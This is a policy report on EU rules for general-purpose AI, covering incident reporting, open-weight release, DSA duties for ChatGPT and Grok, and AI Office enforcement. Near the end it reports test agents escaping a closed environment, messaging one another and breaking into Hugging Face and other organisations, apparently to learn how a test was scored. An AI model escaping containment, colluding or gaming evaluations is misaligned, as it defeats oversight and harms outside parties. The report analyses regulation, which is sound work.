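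The approach would not suit every risk. Lawmakers can describe a fake nude quite precisely, but a ban on systems that might help a hacker would cover nearly every model that can write software.

### Watching the model in use

A cannot test everything its customers will do with the model. The European Commission's Code requires A to gather information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects, and the tools it uses, for as long as the model is on the market. A uses this information to decide whether the risks are still acceptable and whether to update the Model Report.

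If A runs its own chatbot, it must monitor the model there. It can also collect complaints, offer anonymous reporting channels, pay people who find faults, and talk to groups that the model may affect. Some misuse will never lead to a complaint, because criminals who use the model for a successful break-in have no reason to report it. To find such cases, A can search public forums, software collections and known malware for signs that people are using its model. It can also monitor the model's written reasoning that users do not see.

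#### Outside evaluators

Providers must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to any written reasoning it produces. These evaluators, like the testers who assess the model before release, must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt.

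The Code also protects the evaluators. A cannot train its models on their tests without permission, and cannot sue them or block their accounts for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to make threats. A can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

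These terms are fairly generous to researchers, but A still chooses who gets access. It must publish its selection criteria, which makes it harder to admit only friendly evaluators. But the Code sets no minimum number of evaluators, so A and the AI Office may disagree about how many are adequate.

#### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A's safety duties do not override these users' privacy rights, because the Act leaves EU data protection law in force. The Code suggests keeping privacy-preserving logs and analysing metadata, such as when and how often an account sends requests. Outside evaluators who come across personal data must collect only what they need and delete it as soon as the law allows.

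Monitoring can intrude on many people even when the detection program is accurate. Suppose A's service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve a serious attempt to plan an attack. A program that detects 99 percent of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations would find 99 attempts but also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flagged conversation in a thousand would be a real attempt, and staff who checked them all would read many private messages.

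A could have a second program check the flagged conversations before any person sees them. It could also begin with metadata, and read the text only when an account shows a suspicious pattern. Both would better protect users' privacy, but would probably miss some real attempts. Business customers may limit monitoring further. A hospital might insist that A keep no record of its patients' data, and A would then depend on the hospital to report problems.

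### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for the hospital's discharge letters because a doctor signs each letter and the patient decides whether to take the pills.

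A single death is enough to require an incident report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* contrasts this threshold with the much larger harms that the Act mentions for systemic-risk models, such as "major accidents" and "disruptions of critical sectors". The lower threshold is useful because several reports about individual patients could reveal a common fault before it harmed thousands.

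The duty can also arise before release. The Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development or use. If A's unreleased model damaged another company's computers during a test, A might therefore have to report the damage.

The Code sets these deadlines for the first report, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model led to, or probably led to | Deadline |
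|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, a breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, perhaps partly because a failure in a power network can spread within hours, so the authorities need to know quickly.

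The five-day rule does not fit well with the Act, whose definition of a "serious incident" does not list cybersecurity breaches. If someone steals A's weights but has not yet harmed anyone, the theft may not meet that definition. An early warning has to come before the harm, so A would be wise to report the theft anyway.

The time limit for reporting starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, regardless of when the harm occurred. The provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even if it has no proof.

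The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes what A is doing and what A recommends the authorities do. A can omit facts it does not yet have if it records that they are missing. Until A resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. A must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, including near misses. A must keep its records for at least five years.

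The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A company may hesitate to describe its failures while lawyers are preparing claims against it. The law firm act legal's note on the form, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, points out that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

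### A death that first looked like a doctor's mistake

Suppose a medical device company has built a discharge-letter tool on A's model. A letter leaves out a warning about two medicines, and the patient takes both and dies. At first, the hospital blames the doctor who signed the letter.

| Date | What happens | What A must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The patient dies | Nothing yet, because A does not know |
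| 2 April | The hospital finds the missing warning and tells the device company | Nothing yet |
| 20 April | The device company traces the omission to A's model and informs A | Begin counting ten days |
| 28 April | A second hospital reports a similar death | A may add it to the report it is preparing |
| 30 April | | Send the first report by this date |
| 28 May | A is still looking for the cause | Send the first update |
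| 25 June | A has found the cause and is testing a correction | Send the second update |
| 10 July | A installs the correction and completes its other measures | The incident counts as resolved |
| 8 September | | Send the final report by this date |

If the ten days had run from the patient's death, they would have ended on 13 March, almost three weeks before anyone noticed the missing warning. Counting from when the company becomes aware of the incident is therefore reasonable, but it may give more time to a company that looks less carefully. To prevent this, the Code requires A to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A must also tell customers and other companies how to report problems.

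There could still be a dispute about when A became aware. Suppose the device company had asked A's support staff on 10 April why letters sometimes omitted warnings, without mentioning a death. A would have known about the fault, but not that it had contributed to an incident. It could reasonably argue that the ten days had not begun, though it would have had good reason to ask whether anyone had been harmed.

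A should act without waiting for the reporting dates. The same omission could be endangering patients in hundreds of other hospitals, so A might have to withdraw the faulty version or warn its customers on 20 April. The final report should also cover related near misses, such as cases where a pharmacist noticed in time that a letter lacked the warning.

Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the device company may have to report separately under Article 73 of the Act if its tool is a high-risk system. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers that duty but not Article 55 reports. The authorities might then receive two reports about one death, from companies that each know only part of what happened.

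If the tool had used the small hospital model trained with 10^24 FLOP, its developer would have no duty to report under Article 55, regardless of how many patients died. The authorities would have to rely on the rules for high-risk systems and medical devices, or on the hospitals.

### When anyone can download the weights

If A lets anyone download the model's weights, its duties for systemic risk still apply, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover them. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, therefore shows no exception for testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents or cybersecurity. But A's duty under the Code to protect the weights against theft ends once it has published them.

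The other duties continue, but A loses most of the means of carrying them out:

| Measure | If customers use A's online service | If they have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training data | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | The same, until someone trains it on the missing material |
| Training to refuse | Users must find a jailbreak | Users can also train the refusals away |
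| Filters | A runs them | Users can leave them out |
| Customer checks | A can close an account | A can check people only before the download |
| Monitoring | A can examine use of its service | A depends on public information and voluntary reports |
| Correcting a fault | A can replace the model for everyone | A can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Withdrawal | A can switch the model off | A can stop offering it but cannot recall the copies |

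Incident reports also become less reliable, because A may never learn that a downloaded copy was involved, though it must still report within the same deadlines. In the hospital case, the device company might run the weights on its own computers and have no regular contact with A. Without a contract or a support service, the device company might not know whom to inform.

The law also leaves a gap when somebody removes the safeguards. Removing refusals can take far less than a third of the original training compute, the threshold in the Commission's guidelines, so whoever does it will usually not take on a model provider's duties. The ban on intimate images can still apply to a company that uses the weights to build a nudification app. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a developer that publishes only weights, because a model without an interface is not normally an AI system.

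The decision before release therefore matters much more. The Code requires safeguards to suit the way a company distributes its model and to withstand attempts to remove them. For A's model at tier 2, customer checks might make computer control acceptable through an online service, but they would not prevent misuse of downloaded copies. A would have to keep the weights private or show that the model is acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals.

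A could also offer the model as an online service first and publish the weights later if it found no serious problems. The Code lists this as a possible safeguard, and Uuk and colleagues included a similar approach among their 27 measures. A few months of monitoring would reveal some faults while A could still correct them for everyone. It would reveal less about what people could do after retraining the model, so A would have to test that itself.

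Regulators have good reasons not to make open release too difficult. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' data on site, and can keep using a version it trusts if the developer goes bankrupt or releases a bad update. Researchers can examine the weights without asking the developer for access. Downloadable models also give small companies an alternative to a few large suppliers, which could reduce the dependence that worries Cecchetti and colleagues. Much of this benefit disappears if complying with the rules is so expensive that only the richest companies can publish a model.

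Shared faults remain a problem when models are released openly. If thousands of hospitals download the same model, they all receive its errors, and some will keep using the faulty version long after the developer has corrected it. An online service can spread a bad update to every hospital overnight, but the correction can reach them just as quickly.

The strongest reason for strict rules on downloadable models is that nobody can undo their release. If a developer discovers after a month that its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it can restrict its online service the same day, but it cannot recover the downloaded copies. The marginal-risk argument, that one more downloadable model adds little danger, is fair for a model weaker than those already in circulation, but it does not justify releasing the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

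It therefore seems reasonable to require more evidence before an open release than before a limited online service, but only for abilities that could cause very serious harm. A developer could publish a weaker model with few formalities, while a model approaching a high risk tier would need independent tests by testers who had removed its safeguards. The Act partly follows this approach, because most open models fall outside the duties for systemic risk. But it first selects models by training compute, so a small downloadable model with a dangerous speciality could still escape these tests.

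## Duties on the service: ChatGPT and Grok under the Digital Services Act

All of Company A's duties described so far come from the model it trained. A company whose service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has further duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied these duties to a chatbot in its own right. Grok was already covered as part of X, a social network with the same duties.

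### How a chatbot became a search engine

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which are services that transmit, store or help people find information that mostly comes from others. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, at first answered only from what its model had learned in training, so it was hard to see whose information it was passing on. OpenAI added web search in October 2024. Users no longer have to switch it on, because ChatGPT automatically determines whether a question needs the live web and, if so, answers with links to its sources.

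The legal definition of a search engine, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and return results "in any format". A written answer can therefore be a search result, as can a list of links. Some websites refuse to appear in ChatGPT's results, but this doesn't disqualify it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that even Google indexes only a fraction of the web.

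Search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. OpenAI reported 120.4 million users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal reported a figure of about 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold. The Commission concluded that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". OpenAI did not contest this, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

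Designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and does not imply that OpenAI has done anything wrong. It does not depend on training compute, so OpenAI's DSA duties would stay the same if it replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one far below the AI Act's compute threshold. ChatGPT's designation also does not cover separate products, such as a hospital tool that connects directly to OpenAI's model.

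### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The main ones are these:

| Article | Duty | What it might mean for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on them | Study the effects on elections, children and mental health, among other things |
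| 35 | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks | Change the design, test more, or tell users more about accuracy |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | An outside firm, which OpenAI chooses, checks whether it complies |
| 38 | Offer at least one recommendation system that does not use profiling | Perhaps let users switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions |
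| 39 | Publish an archive of advertisements | Show which advertisements ran and whom they targeted |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and researchers | Let outsiders study the risks and whether OpenAI's measures work |

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

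A recent case against Meta gives some idea of how thorough the assessments must be. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta had identified the risk of fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how severe the harm was, or studied tactics that fraudsters used repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures recommending an investment. OpenAI would therefore probably not satisfy Article 34 by listing "election misinformation" as a risk each year and describing its existing filters.

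Some of the other duties don't fit a chatbot well. Lawmakers wrote Article 38 for services that rank posts or products, whereas ChatGPT selects sources and blends them into one answer. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks switching off memory might satisfy the article, but notes that the chatbot would still adapt to anything the user revealed earlier in the same conversation, such as an illness or a political opinion.

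Advertising raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI began showing advertisements beneath ChatGPT's answers in 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. Article 39 requires the archive to include the main criteria used to target particular groups of people, and OpenAI could argue that a hint describes a conversation, not a group. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to rule out this interpretation in guidelines, because disclosing the hints would reveal whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about subjects such as symptoms of depression.

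Article 40 of the DSA is probably the largest addition to what the AI Act requires. The Code of Practice lets a provider choose its outside evaluators, but under the DSA, researchers who pass an official vetting process can request data for studying systemic risks. Others, including non-profit groups, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the example of AlgorithmWatch, which is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Public data will reveal less about ChatGPT than about a social network, because most conversations are private. It is also unclear how far vetted access goes. Natali Helberger, a law professor interviewed in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025),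 asks whether it could extend to training data or even model weights.

### A voter asks when the polls close

The risks OpenAI must assess include those to elections. For example, it might test ChatGPT on practical voting questions, such as when polls close and which documents voters must bring, and find that one answer in ten is wrong or out of date.

If two million voters in an EU country each asked one such question, ChatGPT would give about 200,000 faulty answers. Most would probably not stop anyone from voting, since people also hear about elections from posters, letters and neighbours. To estimate the actual harm, OpenAI would need to know how many people rely on ChatGPT's answer alone and whether the errors are concentrated, because a thousand wrong answers in one town whose polling station has moved matter more than a thousand spread across the country.

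One test in English would not be enough. ChatGPT might perform differently in Slovak or Maltese, which have less text to learn from, and on local elections that few websites cover. A test in January also cannot show whether ChatGPT will correctly give a deadline that changes in September, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test shortly before each major election.

OpenAI would also have to test the ordinary website or app, because the DSA concerns the service that people use. But the AI Act's Code of Practice requires tests on a version with few safeguards, so one set of results is not enough for both laws.

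If the errors posed a serious enough risk, Article 35 would require OpenAI to reduce it. For example, OpenAI might have ChatGPT link to the official election website whenever someone asked how to vote.

### Does the designation cover ordinary conversation?

The main legal dispute is whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. If ChatGPT searches for an answer to the voter's question and misreads the electoral office's page, the designation clearly covers the error. Coverage is less clear if ChatGPT answers from its training data and gives the opening hours from the previous election.

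In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) reads the designation narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversational function. The official user figure supports this reading because it counts only people who use search. Oddly, the law would then exempt answers generated without search, which are riskier because they are more likely to be out of date. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often.

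Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ChatGPT's ordinary chat function as one. Even if it is not, they argue, OpenAI must still examine how the model's training and design affect which sources ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites. They note that the designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and consider this consistent with earlier decisions such as the one on Snapchat. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, so that example seems to favour a narrow reading that excludes ordinary conversation.

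Lorente and Gardhouse, whose article in the *Internet Policy Review* came out six months before the designation, go furthest. They consider ChatGPT a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Search engines store people's queries to improve and personalise results, so they are a kind of hosting service, the DSA's term for services that store information at users' request.
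- ChatGPT stores prompts in the same way, because people expect to return to their conversations.
- Paying users can also create "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and make them available to everyone. A hosting service that spreads users' material to the public is an online platform.

They also argue that even a chatbot without web access works like a search engine, because the model's parameters hold knowledge from the internet much as an index does.

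The point about custom GPTs is the most convincing. A published custom GPT that gives users instructions for fraud resembles a harmful post on a social network more than a search result. But the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown, so nobody can tell whether this function alone would reach 45 million users. The argument about chat without web access is weaker, because the law refers to searching websites and a model that answers from its parameters does not visit any. If stored knowledge were enough, a chatbot trained on an old encyclopaedia would also nearly count as a search engine.

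Some lawyers think the Commission had already stretched the category by considering ChatGPT for it. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three basic types of intermediary, which transmit information, store it temporarily or host it. Barata accepted that some of its features are search, but said a tool that helps people search differs from one that delivers "elaborated answers". Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a 2023 paper in which Hacker and others rejected the hosting label because the model, not the user, generates the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for ChatGPT's answers and base their case for hosting on prompts and custom GPTs instead.

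Who writes the text also matters for liability. Platforms are generally not liable for what users upload, a protection known as a "safe harbour". Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's material, and might have given OpenAI the same protection. The Commission therefore had good reason to prefer the search label. The argument is weaker against the hybrid view, because Lorente and Gardhouse do not treat the chatbot's answers as users' material.

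The reading based on related systems seems the most workable of these. Search and conversation share one text box and usually one model, and users often cannot choose which one produces an answer. The Commission also described ChatGPT as a whole, not just its search function, as the service that qualifies. But it has not publicly settled the point. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether the two functions are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show which reading the company has adopted, and the Commission can then accept or challenge it.

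The counting method will matter more for smaller chatbots. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everybody who uses ChatGPT, because the software, not the user, determines when to search. A rival with 60 million users in the EU, of whom 40 million see search results in an average month, would exceed the threshold by their method but not by OpenAI's.

### Grok and the images on X

X was already a very large online platform, so it had to assess the risks of functions it added and did not need a new designation for Grok. An unnamed Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, "as Grok is" (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*).

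In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them with a short prompt. Some of the photographs showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to LexisNexis. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) puts the period at less than two weeks, which implies more than 200,000 images a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the watchdog's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X's own records should allow a more exact count than these outside figures.

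On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* cites reports that people could still use similar tools elsewhere, including on Grok's own website. X later added safeguards against undressing real people in images.

On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X met two duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The first is to assess and reduce the risks from Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental health. The second is to send the Commission a special risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact on those risks. X could have broken the second duty even if Grok had never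 produced an illegal image, so that breach may be easier to prove. The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation of X's recommender system to cover the switch to a system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. X might argue that the chatbot is a separate service, but Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical connections between the two that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. The dispute over ChatGPT's chat function also depends on what counts as a related system. A decision on Grok could therefore affect OpenAI too, although a chatbot inside a social network is not quite the same as two functions of one chatbot.

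The reports also handled the danger itself badly, mostly treating child protection as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. One report classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. That judgement may have been defensible when people had to find or make such images elsewhere, but not once the platform had a tool that made them on request. A test before launch, using a photograph of a consenting adult and a one-line request, would probably have revealed the problem in minutes.

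X may have had few people to run such a test. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle still described its outcome as open. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for separate breaches of the DSA's transparency rules. In July 2026 it approved a plan by X to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The US government has since joined Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

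Enforcement under the DSA can be slow. In the Meta case, the Commission took more than two and a half years from opening proceedings to issuing preliminary findings, and Meta can still reply before any final decision. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028. The Grok investigation did little for the people in the photographs, though it may still push other companies to test image tools before launch.

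Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on AI systems that generate such images when it had not fully enforced its existing rules. The question is fair for Grok on X, but the ban also covers a "nudification" app with 200,000 users, which the DSA's systemic-risk duties do not cover.

### Two laws for one chatbot

OpenAI must now manage the risks of its models under the AI Act and those of ChatGPT under the DSA. Some dangers fall under both:

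| Danger | Under the DSA | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gives voters the wrong date | A risk to elections | Hard to treat as systemic, because better models make fewer such errors |
| A chatbot undresses people in photographs | A risk of spreading illegal content | The ban applies, whatever the size of the service |
| A model helps to plan a biological attack | A risk to public security, if it can happen through the service | The provider must test the model itself, before release |

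The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is meant to prevent the AI Act and the DSA from interfering with each other. Recital 32 covers AI systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or that form part of one. For these systems, the "first point of entry" is the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit. The Commission staff who enforce the DSA may then ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether one of the AI Act's bans applies. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

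In the voting example, OpenAI would therefore begin with its DSA assessment. If the assessment suggested that the model also deceived people deliberately, the DSA staff could consult the AI Office, which might already have OpenAI's Model Report. When setting a fine, each authority must take into account any final penalty for the same conduct under the other law.

The recital also seriously limits enforcement, because authorities may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having documents they handed over for one purpose used against them for another. But a company has little reason to agree if the information shows a breach. The AI Office or the DSA staff could therefore hold evidence that the other team is not allowed to use, even though both belong to the Commission.

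Lena-Maria Böswald of the German think tank interface expected the designation to influence what regulators demand of every large generative AI system in the EU. Böswald notes in BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) that OpenAI already manages risks under the AI Act, but that the DSA "could widen the scope".

A single risk matrix for both laws could make the work easier to coordinate. It might have a row for each danger and separate columns for the model and the service. In the row for false voting information, OpenAI could enter how often the model is wrong without web access, how often ChatGPT is wrong with it, how many people ask, and what the company does about the errors at each stage. The AI Office and the DSA staff would then at least be discussing the same danger in the same terms, and OpenAI would not have to describe it twice. The matrix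 would also make it easier to notice a danger that each team had left to the other.

A common format would not remove the differences between the laws. Whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models matters only under the AI Act, so the same row of the matrix could require action under one law and none under the other. For both teams to use the matrix, either the rule on consent would also have to change or companies would have to agree in advance. Otherwise, only one team might be able to act on the most informative entries.

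## What the EU regulator can demand and enforce

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask providers of general-purpose models for information and for access to the models, but could not compel them to give either. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic remained under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried officials. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would get access to Mythos, "if needed", once the Office's enforcement powers began. They began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into another company's computers.

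### Four powers

The powers formally belong to the Commission, which uses them through the AI Office. In order of severity, they are these:

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it might mean for company A |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A hands over its test records |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and request access to it | Experts test A's safeguards themselves |
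| 93 | Request corrections or new safeguards, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A suspends computer control |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A pays for the breach |

Some of these powers depend on earlier steps, but the Commission does not have to use them all in a strict order. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to help and ask for the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It therefore needs people who can carry out evaluations before it can use this power, which is one of its most important.

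Fines can come earlier. Article 101 covers intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, incomplete or misleading answers, and refusals to give access. Stan points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that refusing an information request is punishable in itself, wherever the company has its headquarters. The first refusal may not lead to a fine, however. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

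The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, half the maximum it could face under the Digital Services Act (DSA). For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum of €15 million would be 30 percent of its annual turnover.

Suppose A states in its Model Report that only customers it has checked can use computer control, but complaints suggest that anyone can. The Office could request A's records, then test the checks itself, and finally ask A to suspend the function. A could offer to improve the checks, and the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell A its preliminary findings and hear A's reply. A can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

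According to the European Commission's questions and answers on enforcement, the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. These talks have continued since August, but companies now know what may follow if they do not cooperate.

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert does not oblige the Office to act, but it is one of the grounds on which the Office can evaluate a model.

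Three other channels are open to people outside the panel, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains for the Chinese business news service Yicai:

- Any person or organisation can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises.
- Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.
- People who work with a provider can report suspected breaches confidentially.

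The device company behind the hospital's discharge letters could use the second channel if A refused to explain the model's known weaknesses. Whistleblowers matter most for models that a company has not released, because those models have no customers who could complain.

### Some AI systems as well as models

The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the two groups in the amended Article 75(1). The first covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model. It excludes products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, the courts or elections. The second covers systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine under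 the DSA.

| System | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Grok as part of X | AI Office |
| A letter-writing tool that a hospital builds on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| A medical device that OpenAI builds on its own model | National authority |

When A connects its own model to a bank account, one authority can therefore examine both the model and the finished agent. When company D connects A's model to a bank account, the AI Office supervises A and a national authority supervises D. The national authority may not be ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

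The Office's procedures for AI systems are also unfinished. In November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on rules on time limits and on companies' access to the evidence against them. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the draft but wants better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

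### What signing the Code changes

Signatories of the Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. They have the same legal duties as other providers, but the AI Office supervises them differently. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the Office concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that has not signed might show that it complies by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and access, because the Office knows less about how the company works.

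Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected particularly to the copyright rules. The Office can therefore judge xAI's work on systemic risk against the Code, but xAI has to show another way that it meets its duties on documentation and copyright.

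Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company's models are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code before their agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Lawfare argues that the Office's first enforcement decisions will show providers whether to treat the Code as a serious framework or a gesture. If the Office treats signatories the same as companies that refused to sign, companies will have little reason to sign the next version.

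### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had used the previous year to prepare their documents and check whether their models posed systemic risks.

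The EU sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions were about copyright. Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had ignored earlier informal questions.

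Some providers of the most advanced models had to answer further questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how they prevent people, or the AI itself, from stealing the model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety advice from outsiders
- how they monitor the model's use after release.

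These questions follow the Code closely. Virkkunen added in October that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office did not question every provider because it had already been in close contact with some, so a company that received no request is not necessarily free of suspicion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

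In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, including its flagship, Sol, in an environment that was meant to be closed. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models escaped and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Stan describes the aim as cheating on the test, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

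Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The events show that the EU can depend on companies for information. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv had reported earlier, in a headline, that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

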